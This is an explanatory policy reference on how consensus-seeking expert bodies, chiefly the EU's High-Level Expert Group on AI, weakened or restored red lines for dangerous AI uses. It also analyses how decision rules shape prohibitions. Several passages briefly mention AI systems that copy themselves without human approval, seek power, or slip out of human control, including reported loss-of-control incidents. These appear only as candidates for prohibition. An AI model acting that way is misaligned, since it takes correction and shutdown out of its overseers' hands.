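# How Consensus-Seeking Expert Bodies Handle Red Lines for Dangerous AI Uses

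## What counts as a red line, and which bodies are asked to draw one?

In AI policy, a red line is a categorical prohibition on a use or capability of AI, which no expected benefit can outweigh. For example, a law might forbid governments to rank citizens by their social behaviour (a use), or a rule might forbid building systems that can copy themselves without human approval (a capability). Governments and companies seldom write such prohibitions unaided. They convene committees, many of which include company employees and work by consensus, meaning that a text passes when no member maintains an objection. A well-known committee with company members is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), which sat from 2018 to 2020. Critics suspect that company members cause such bodies to weaken proposed prohibitions. Testing that suspicion requires distinguishing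 prohibitions from weaker measures and knowing who sits on these bodies and how they decide.

### Red lines, thresholds and requirements

People who write about AI define "red line" differently. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a threshold of unacceptable model capabilities "regardless of any mitigations", and adds that no definition is universally accepted. The survey put 98 statements to experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a wider definition that covers uses of AI as well as the behaviour of AI systems. So does the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international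 agreement. Under either definition, a red line applies whatever safeguards are added. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable however well they are managed.

A risk threshold is a level of harm, expressed as probability and severity, above which a developer must take further precautions. A capability threshold pairs something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, with the safeguards that would make that ability acceptable. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) quote that promise in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for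 Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies and governments on carrying it out, and state that they do not draw red lines themselves. The promise allows a company that reaches such a threshold to continue once its safeguards are adequate. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues tended to agree that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate (a mean of 1.13 on a scale from −2 to 2).

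A safety requirement allows an activity but obliges someone to, for example, test the system or keep a person in charge of it, while a stated concern imposes no obligation.

### A scale for comparing drafts

Committees move between these forms as they redraft, sometimes by changing a single verb. The five steps below are this reference's own tool for comparing drafts, and they use live facial recognition by police as the example. The sample wordings are invented for illustration.

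| Step | How a text might read |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Police shall not use live facial recognition in public places. |
| Prohibition with exceptions | Police shall not use live facial recognition in public places, except to avert an imminent threat to life or to find a suspect in a serious crime. |
| Condition | Police may use live facial recognition in public places once a judge has approved the operation and an independent laboratory has tested the system. |
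| Concern | Live facial recognition in public places raises serious questions about privacy and freedom of assembly. |
| Silence | The text does not mention facial recognition. |

Softening is a fall in the strength of a text between drafts, down this scale. A rise is hardening.

The second row is close to European law. Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, these include a genuine threat of a terrorist attack and the search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

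A single provision can also fall on two steps at once, as both a prohibition and a condition. An amendment to the AI Act gave companies until 2 December 2026 to end certain practices involving sexual images. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the amendment bans outright any system whose intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, but only if the provider has not put reasonable safety measures in place. Lawyers and officials call both parts a ban, although the second works as a condition.

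A rule's strength also depends on more than its wording. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that jurisdictions with only two or three prohibitions almost always phrase them as absolute, sometimes in non-binding guidance. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions they recorded, 27 name no means of detecting a breach. In the EU, where the prohibitions are part of a product regulation system with supervisors, 90 percent are conditional. A text near the top of the scale may therefore constrain less in practice than one a step below it.

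An inspector cannot enforce a red line that nobody can test, and the guest post on the OECD site compares two candidates on this point. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a technical definition seems within reach. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system that gathers computing power for a harmless task might fit the description. Yet a sharper definition may miss the danger that prompted it. One researcher in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. Another, formerly at a leading AI laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

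A committee that narrows a definition may be fixing a prohibition or weakening it, and the two edits can look identical. If the new draft permits something the old one forbade, the prohibition is weaker, whatever reason the drafters give.

### Uses and capabilities

A red line on a use binds the people who deploy a system. For example, a police force may own software that could track everyone in a public square but be forbidden to use it that way. If the red line is on a capability, it binds the developer, who must show that the system cannot or will not do the forbidden thing even when a user asks. Inspectors can test for a capability before release, but they can punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it.

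Lawmakers have mostly prohibited uses of AI, rather than capabilities or outcomes. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya. By 30 July 2026 they had found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, models that can perform many different tasks. Ninety of these address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harm however it comes about. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates. Only 39 of the 127 are absolute, so fewer than a third would qualify as red lines in the strict sense.

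The researchers argue that prohibitions cluster where criminal law or online safety law already provided a way to introduce them, and that nothing comparable existed for the dangers that dominate international debate. They found one prohibition on helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. The count excludes the United States, China, voluntary company commitments and all defence matters, so it does not represent the world as a whole.

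The wording on loss of control, which means roughly that people can no longer correct or shut down a system, varies widely in the mapping. Emirati ethics documents contain categorical statements against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories not to proceed in certain circumstances. On the five-step scale, the Emirati statements are a nonbinding prohibition and the rest are conditions. These differences are not softening, because the four texts are separate documents rather than successive drafts of one.

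### Four kinds of body

The bodies that governments ask to draw such lines differ most in who may join.

A multi-stakeholder body takes its members from companies, universities, civil society and sometimes government. A current example is the EU's Advisory Forum on AI, which has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 67* requires a "balanced selection" of members that includes industry, start-ups, academia and civil society.

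A scientific advisory committee selects people for their knowledge, and they speak for themselves. The AI Act also created one. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. They can warn the Commission's AI Office about systemic risks, and on 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members' declarations of interest are public and that no member may work for an AI provider or be under contract to one, a rule that sets the panel apart from the forum.

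In an intergovernmental panel, experts write reports and governments approve them. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. In a negotiating group of governments, state delegations bargain over the text without expert authors. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used such a group to write its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the organisation joined the negotiation, five of them Latin American and none African.

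### How they decide, and what the decision is worth

A body adopts a text by consensus when no member maintains an objection, without taking a vote. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. A doubtful member can let a consensus text pass by staying silent, but would have to vote for it under unanimity. One determined member can block a text under either rule. Under a simple majority, a text passes with more than half of the votes, and a lone objector can only put the disagreement on record.

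Many bodies mix these rules. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, quotes the Commission's standard rules for expert groups as calling for consensus "in principle". If a group votes, a simple majority decides, and members who voted against or abstained may attach a minority report to the main text, summarizing their reasons. The Scientific Panel's most serious step is to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. Instead of consensus, the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, requires at least a simple majority of the panel for such an alert.

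Most of these bodies only advise, so the Commission may ignore an expert group's recommendation to ban a use. Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, is law, and a company that breaches it faces penalties. Regulators can still rely on advisory texts. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its overview of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on the Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5. Softening in an advisory text therefore matters to the extent that lawmakers and regulators follow it, and lawmakers can restore a prohibition that their advisers removed.

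### What would show systematic softening

One weakened text proves that softening can happen, but an investigator would have to find it repeatedly, across bodies not chosen for their notoriety, to call it systematic.

For each case, the investigator needs an early draft that ranks higher on the scale than the final text. Dated drafts show that the wording was softened, but not why. The investigator therefore also needs evidence of who asked for the change, such as written comments, tracked edits or members' testimony, because government officials, the secretariat and the committee's own lawyers can all have reasons to prefer milder words. Finally, the investigator needs to compare the committee with similar bodies that have no company members. If those bodies soften their texts just as often, companies are probably not the main cause.

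The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel advise under the same law, but only the forum admits industry. Their jobs also differ, since the panel watches general-purpose models for systemic risk, while the forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards. A difference between their texts could therefore come from the task as easily as from the membership.

Opinion surveys help only a little. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54, the second-highest score among the 98 statements). They rejected leaving the job to AI companies alone (−1.43), but still favoured panels that include companies alongside governments, academics and civil society (1.08). Private-sector respondents were less supportive of a duty to tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold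 (an average of 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else). This difference between individuals' opinions does not show that anyone changed a committee's text.

A fair count of changes to red lines must include cases where they were strengthened as well as weakened. For example, *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the final AI Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission had first proposed.

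The public record makes investigators more likely to make that mistake. The Commission's rules require "meaningful and complete" minutes and, as the European Ombudsman notes, allow expert groups to deliberate in public. In *European Commission reforms expert groups*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament objected that deliberations stay secret unless a majority votes otherwise before each meeting. Other organisers promise anonymity so that people will speak freely. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) draws on expert discussions of red lines held under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from attributing remarks. Readers can therefore learn which arguments came up but not whether a company employee made them.

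The public hears mostly about the conflicts in closed meetings. Journalists write about a member who resigns or leaks a draft, but they have little to report when a committee quietly agrees on a firm prohibition. Suppose that five of twenty committees soften a red line and the press covers four of them, but it covers only two of the fifteen that keep their limits. Anyone relying on the coverage would see four softened red lines in six cases and estimate the rate at two thirds, when it is actually a quarter.

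Softening can also occur without open disagreement. A member who expects a company to object may never propose the prohibition. The first draft and the final text are then both at "condition", so comparing them shows no softening, even if fear of the objection decided the outcome. Only interviews or early correspondence could reveal such a case.

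## What happened to the red lines of the European Commission's expert group?

The HLEG started with a list of AI uses that Europe should forbid. Its April 2019 ethics guidelines forbade none of them outright. Eleven weeks later, the group recommended banning one of them, the mass scoring of individuals. The case became well known because a member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, publicly blamed industry for the lack of prohibitions in the guidelines.

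The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for two non-binding documents. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the work from inside the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ethics guidelines were for people who build, deploy or use AI, while the second document advised European institutions and national governments on policy and investment.

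### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to work out non-negotiable red lines for the use of AI. Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. The list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring like that practised in China, automated facial recognition to identify people, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

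A draft of the guidelines then leaked. According to Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, it had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", with a non-exhaustive list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". This wording is a prohibition, the top step of the scale. Freshfields did not reproduce the list, so the ratings below assume that it matched Metzinger and Bergmann's.

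The official draft, AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), came out on 18 December 2018 with the section's heading changed to "Critical concerns raised by AI". At the start of the section, the members admit that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed areas raise concerns, and they ask the public for help.

The wording underneath had softened too. The members wrote that identifying people is sometimes desirable, for instance to detect fraud or terrorist financing, but that it raises "strong concerns" where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justifies it. On covert AI, they wrote that people always have to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that developers should make them aware or let them find out on request. They warned that general scoring of citizens' "moral personality" by public authorities endangers freedom.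 They asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out when scoring is limited to one field, such as schools or driving licences.

On autonomous weapons, the members feared an uncontrollable arms race but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. They supported a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for negotiations on a binding international ban, but did not write their own call for one. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, later wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that Parliament had passed the resolution by 566 votes to 47.

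The last subsection dealt with long-term risks: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The members admitted for a second time that they disagreed, and called the subject "highly controversial".

One prohibition stayed in the December draft, in a chapter on fundamental rights rather than the section on concerns: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A few pages later, the group treated scoring as something to limit.

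The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the final guidelines appeared on 8 April. They dropped the sentence with "never". The section on critical concerns now allowed scoring only with a clear justification and by proportionate and fair means. The passage on identification became slightly stricter, requiring a clear basis in existing law. The disclosure rule for covert AI hardly changed.

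The section on long-term risks shrank to a short paragraph on the need for regular assessment. The examples moved to a footnote, which recorded that many members thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", which overstates the cut.

### The ban that came back

The group's second document followed on 26 June 2019. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders include the group members Catelijne Muller and Virginia Dignum, summarised it in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary's first highlight is a ban on "mass scale scoring of individuals", and its second is a call to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that a pervasive surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme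 levels".

The group also hardened its position on covert AI. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reported that the group now wanted a "mandatory self-identification" system that would require anyone deploying an AI system to disclose that it is not human. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* adds that the experts spoke out against lethal weapons.

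Even the phrase "red lines" returned. *An EU Approach to AI*, from the Irish think tank IIEA, notes that the group called on stakeholders to "define red lines" while cautioning against excessive regulation. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, welcomed the scoring ban and the call for red-line criteria, but objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations aimed above all to spread AI as fast as possible.

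The table places each subject on the five-step scale.

| Subject | Original list and leaked draft, 2018 | Draft of December 2018 | Guidelines of April 2019 | Recommendations of June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Prohibition | Concern | Condition: a clear basis in law | Prohibition with exceptions, for mass surveillance only |
| Covert AI | Prohibition | Condition: disclosure, at least on request | Condition: disclosure, at least on request | Condition: disclosure as a legal duty |
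| Citizen scoring | Prohibition | Prohibition in one sentence, condition or concern elsewhere | Condition | Prohibition, for mass-scale scoring |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibition | Concern | Concern | Concern at least |
| Long-term risks | Not rated | Concern | Concern, much shortened | Not rated |

Some of these ratings are debatable. "Refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance" counts as a prohibition with exceptions because the word "disproportionate" permits surveillance that a government considers proportionate. The fall for covert AI is also smaller than it looks, because a ban on AI in disguise and a duty to disclose AI forbid nearly the same conduct. The main loss comes from the words about finding out on request, which would allow a system to pass as human until somebody asks.

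The group weakened its position most when it moved from "red lines" to "critical concerns". It did so before 18 December 2018, when no member of the public had yet commented on an official draft, so the consultation cannot explain the change. Between December and April, the group weakened its text on scoring and long-term risks but tightened its text on identification.

The June recommendations were addressed to policymakers, as Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* notes, and this different audience may help explain why a ban returned. A company that would resist a list of forbidden products in its own code of ethics may not mind advising governments against scoring their citizens. Klöver and Fanta report that Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope,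 shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. If so, an industry lobbyist helped draft the only text that called for a ban. Even so, Pachl later described the part on regulation as "rather watered-down".

### The rule on trade-offs

The April guidelines did keep a general limit. Commenters had asked what a developer should do when ethical principles conflict, and the group responded with a new section on trade-offs. Smuha quotes its central rule, which says that if a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The group added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not to be balanced against other goals.

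Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. That claim is too strong, given the passage on absolute rights. He was more exact in his slides for a March 2019 seminar at the European Parliament, where he wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained, but that there can be situations without an acceptable trade-off.

The remaining rule is still much weaker than the list that was dropped, because it doesn't name any specific use. A company building a scoring system would have to decide for itself whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and under voluntary guidelines nobody would check its decision. When a use is prohibited by name, the committee has already made that judgment.

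### How many members came from industry?

Metzinger's slides divide the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta also count 23 from companies, but they add the lobbying associations and arrive at 26, half the group. Metzinger's three figures already add up to 52, so he must have counted those associations under another heading, most likely civil society.

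EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members. The others are 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. The article does not explain the larger total, but replacements may account for it, since the European Trade Union Confederation got its seat only after an affiliated union withdrew. Depending on how members are counted, industry held between 44 and 50 percent of the seats. EUobserver also cites internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies.

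A head count does not show when a member has more than one connection. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP was connected to the group in three ways: through its employee Markus Noga, its trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ala-Pietilä was also a former Nokia executive.

Some academics also had links to technology companies. EUobserver found at least nine academic and civil society members affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to large technology firms. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, headed a laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft. When he published a paper on AI principles while serving on the group, he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he also joined a Google advisory council, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held a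 Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time on the group. He was also a fellow at a Brussels think tank whose corporate members, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each paid €15,000 a year.

Both men denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had played no part in selecting him and had never interfered. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, suggested that industry funding can make favourable opinions over-represented among experts without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for the posts it funds. Members appointed in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, but the Commission refused EUobserver's request for their declarations, saying they contained personal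 data.

However, funding is a poor predictor of how a given member behaved. Access Now took money from technology companies and still pushed for red lines, and Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped to write them.

### Who asked for the change?

The most direct account comes from Metzinger, who told EUobserver that after several meetings Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had delivered an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." If his account is accurate, this is a clear case of an exit threat, a member's warning that they will leave unless the text changes.

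Metzinger gave a less dramatic account in 2019. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, which reproduces a WIRED article from that May, reports his allegation that allies of the technology industry "convinced" the wider group not to draw red lines. Members may well have argued first and threatened later, but this earlier account describes persuasion rather than an ultimatum, and the published evidence for the ultimatum is Metzinger's word.

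Pachl supports part of his account. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl in particular had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them, but she told WIRED that the group's work had been balanced and had not tilted towards industry. She also praised "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" that had worked hard to find consensus, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), published the day the guidelines appeared. Both statements were about the group in general, and she did not deny in either that companies had objected to the term.

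Microsoft had no seat on the expert group, but it belonged to DigitalEurope. In a public comment on the December draft, Cornelia Kutterer, Microsoft's director for EU government affairs, approved of the decision to present the uses as "concerns" rather than "red lines". Her comment came too late to have caused that decision, but it makes it more believable that DigitalEurope also wanted this wording.

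Company members did not always get their way. EUobserver's sources recalled that Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed pasting part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's text, and that other members refused.

The dispute over long-term risks followed a different pattern. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Dignum and Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed in. The article quotes neither of them on this point, so the reported threat also needs some caution. Smuha confirms that the subject was bitterly disputed, with members arguing about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting.

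Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had commented on the draft, shared Metzinger's disappointment. He wrote that the two of them had prepared some text late in the process but failed to get it into the guidelines (Haggstrom, 2019).

Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups", rejecting the idea that the group simply split into industry and everyone else. Her two examples are general AI as a concern and the principle of beneficence, the idea that AI should do good. Her remark is consistent with the reported threat by Dignum and Floridi. It does little to answer Metzinger's charge about the forbidden uses, because she does not mention the proposed bans on scoring, identification or weapons.

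Smuha had organised the process and was defending it, and Metzinger had lost an argument over his own text, so neither is a disinterested witness. On the uses of AI, the evidence favours the view that industry members pressed for the change and the chair went along with it. It does not show that every industry member did so, or that they would have walked out. The result on long-term risks can be explained without industry pressure.

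Time pressure may also have contributed, since a chair who must deliver an agreed text by a fixed date has reason to cut whatever members still disagree on. The group's 52 members had six months to produce a first draft and nine to finish, and they also had a second report to write. Smuha notes that members criticised the timetable.

### A right to dissent that nobody used

The HLEG followed the Commission's standard rules, under which members seek consensus first and vote if they can't reach it. According to Smuha, this meant no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. Any member could also write a dissenting opinion instead of signing.

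Every member signed the guidelines, including Metzinger. Within days, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called them a compromise he was not proud of, but the best document in the world on the subject, which would be a reason to sign them despite his criticisms.

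The group reached consensus on the guidelines as a whole, and the first page stated that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence. This let the critics sign without endorsing each compromise. It also left no official record of who had wanted the red lines and why, and the public learned of the dispute from interviews.

The members could have voted on the red lines. If all 52 had voted, a majority would have required 27, and industry had only 26 members even by the highest count. Nobody can say how the vote would have gone, because Bergmann had helped write the list and some academics might have opposed it.

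### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger also complained of ethics washing, which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace lawmaking. He argued that companies benefit from long debates about principles because no binding rule can disrupt their business in the meantime. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes use ethical debates in the same way.

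The group had anticipated the objection, writing in the December draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and should not deter it. When commenters complained that the draft still blurred ethics and law, the members set up a small legal task force to separate the two. The final text makes compliance with the law a distinct requirement for trustworthy AI, alongside ethics and technical robustness.

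Smuha adds that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics of their status should have complained to the Commission. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. In its June recommendations, the group then asked the Commission to consider binding rules, including mandatory audits for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the ethics guidelines. But the recommendations, which the December draft had promised for May 2019, appeared in late June. Metzinger may be right that some companies hoped the debate would replace regulation, but the Commission proposed a law in April 2021.

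### The White Paper and Article 5

The Commission next published a White Paper, which sets out options before a legislative proposal, on 19 February 2020. In it, the Commission outlined mandatory requirements for high-risk AI but did not list any forbidden uses. It also announced a public debate on identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

The philosophers Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group. They said officials had not waited for the group's final results, and members had to read about the paper in the press. They liked the plan to assess high-risk systems before they reach the market, but objected that it would leave other harmful systems unchecked. They also condemned the paper for not mentioning autonomous weapons and wondered, without offering evidence,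 whether the arms industry had intervened. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, and this time it included prohibitions. Article 5 of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, treats the subjects on the HLEG's original list very differently:

- **Citizen scoring.** The Act bans social scoring by public and private bodies, but only where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in a context unrelated to the original data. The Commission's proposal had covered public authorities alone.
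- **Identification.** The ban on live facial recognition by police, with its exceptions, does not cover every form of identification without consent.
- **Covert AI.** Article 5 contains no general ban. Another article requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

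The group had discussed long-term risks separately, and these did not lead to a prohibition either. Instead, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must meet the condition of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

Article 5 also bans practices that were not among the four uses reported from Metzinger and Bergmann's list: harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The 2026 amendment on sexual images added another ban, but the group had ended six years earlier, so its advice probably didn't lead to that change.

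The strongest case for the group's influence is on scoring. The group recommended a ban in June 2019, and the Commission proposed one in April 2021. EUobserver also found that five of the seven general requirements in the ethics guidelines, which include safety, transparency and non-discrimination, reached the Commission's proposal. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". Officials were clearly using the group's work, and Smuha notes that such reports often inspire EU policy.

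The White Paper is the main evidence against a direct link. The Commission published it almost eight months after receiving the recommendation to ban mass scoring, yet it proposed no prohibitions. Between the White Paper and the draft law, the Commission held a public consultation, and civil society organisations and members of the European Parliament campaigned for bans. China's scoring systems had also made the subject familiar to politicians who had not read the group's reports. Without internal drafts or testimony from the officials who wrote Article 5, nobody can separate these influences. The group may have helped put a scoring ban on the agenda, but others had to argue for it again after the White Paper left it out.

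## Why might a consensus rule weaken a prohibition?

Metzinger blamed members from companies for the loss of the HLEG's red lines. The group's decision rule may also have contributed, because a committee that needs everyone's agreement can fail to adopt a ban that nearly all its members support. A committee made up entirely of academics would face the same difficulty.

### The arithmetic of a veto

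Suppose each of n members independently accepts a proposed ban with probability p. The chance that all of them accept is pⁿ. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* of the HLEG (2018) capped the group at 30 members. If each of 30 members accepts a ban with probability 0.97, the chance that all accept is 0.40. The Commission eventually appointed 52 members, which lowers the chance to 0.21.

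According to Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity*, about 97 percent of climate scientists endorse the theory that human activities are partly responsible for recent global warming. Even with such broad support, a panel of 30 climate scientists picked at random would have a 60 percent chance of including at least one who does not endorse it.

The table compares consensus with a two-thirds vote.

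| Committee | Chance that nobody objects | Chance that two thirds accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30 members at 0.97 | 0.40 | Almost 1 |
| 52 members at 0.97 | 0.21 | Almost 1 |
| 52 members at 0.99 | 0.59 | Almost 1 |
| 26 members at 0.90 and 26 at 0.99 | 0.05 | Almost 1 |
| 26 members who decide as a bloc at 0.90, and 26 at 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

In the fourth row, half the members are slightly more doubtful than the rest, and the ban almost never survives a consensus rule. Under a two-thirds rule, the ban would fail only if 18 members refused, and on average only about three would.

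The last row no longer assumes that the doubtful half of the members decide independently. Real members read the same evidence and talk to each other, and some may follow a common line. If the doubtful half acts as a bloc, agreement becomes more likely under consensus, because the ban depends on one decision from them instead of 26. But the bloc makes agreement less likely under a two-thirds rule, since its refusal alone defeats the ban.

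The model also leaves out persuasion, which can raise p as talks go on; package deals, in which a member accepts an unwelcome ban in return for something else; and fallback votes. The HLEG could vote by simple majority, although the Commission did not say in its call when members should stop seeking consensus. An objector who expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out, but many bodies that may vote seldom do. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reproduces figures from a database of international environmental agreements. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules, but 79 percent of the rules that governments used in practice.

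### The least ambitious member

When a committee can't agree on a ban, it usually looks for weaker wording. According to the political scientist Arild Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, from his 1980 book on fisheries management, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz).

Suppose a committee of five is divided along the five-step scale. Two members would accept a prohibition, two would go no further than a prohibition with exceptions, and one would accept only a condition. If everyone prefers a weak text to silence, consensus produces a condition. A majority vote could produce a prohibition with exceptions, which four of the five would accept.

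Underdal assumed that the parties are rational, care only about their own gains and judge each measure separately, without trading one issue against another. He later added that a party has a real veto only if the others cannot do without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for instance, took effect even though the United States had repudiated it.

European environmental policy offers evidence both for and against the law. In the 1980s, the member states negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under a unanimity rule. Britain was the least ambitious government, but it gave way after the others compensated its allies and left it isolated. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s. Governments agreed on an ambitious rule after the Community switched to majority voting, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors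 also helped.

A member who wants a ban can sometimes use the veto to get one. Suppose this member would rather have no text than one that only sets conditions on the use, and the other members would rather accept a ban than have no text. The ban is then the only proposal that nobody will block. Companies might prefer a ban to no text if they hope that voluntary guidelines will forestall legislation. The tactic fails if they are content with no text, or if they doubt that the advocate will refuse to sign.

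### What happens when nobody agrees

If a committee needs consensus to act, one member's veto leaves the default in place. Companies may generally sell an AI system unless a law forbids it, so vetoing a proposed ban leaves the use permitted. Medicines have the opposite default. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and if approval required consensus, one objector could keep the drug off the market. The same committee might therefore ban very little if a government asks it which uses to forbid, but keep nearly every ban if asked which existing bans to lift.

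*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) analyses the effect of defaults in West German federalism and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. Scharpf argued that a common defence of unanimity among economists, that nobody agrees to a rule that leaves them worse off, works for a first agreement, when the parties can still act alone if talks fail. Once they have a common policy and cannot leave, failure to agree keeps that policy in force, and a single member who still prefers it can block any change, a situation Scharpf called the joint-decision trap.

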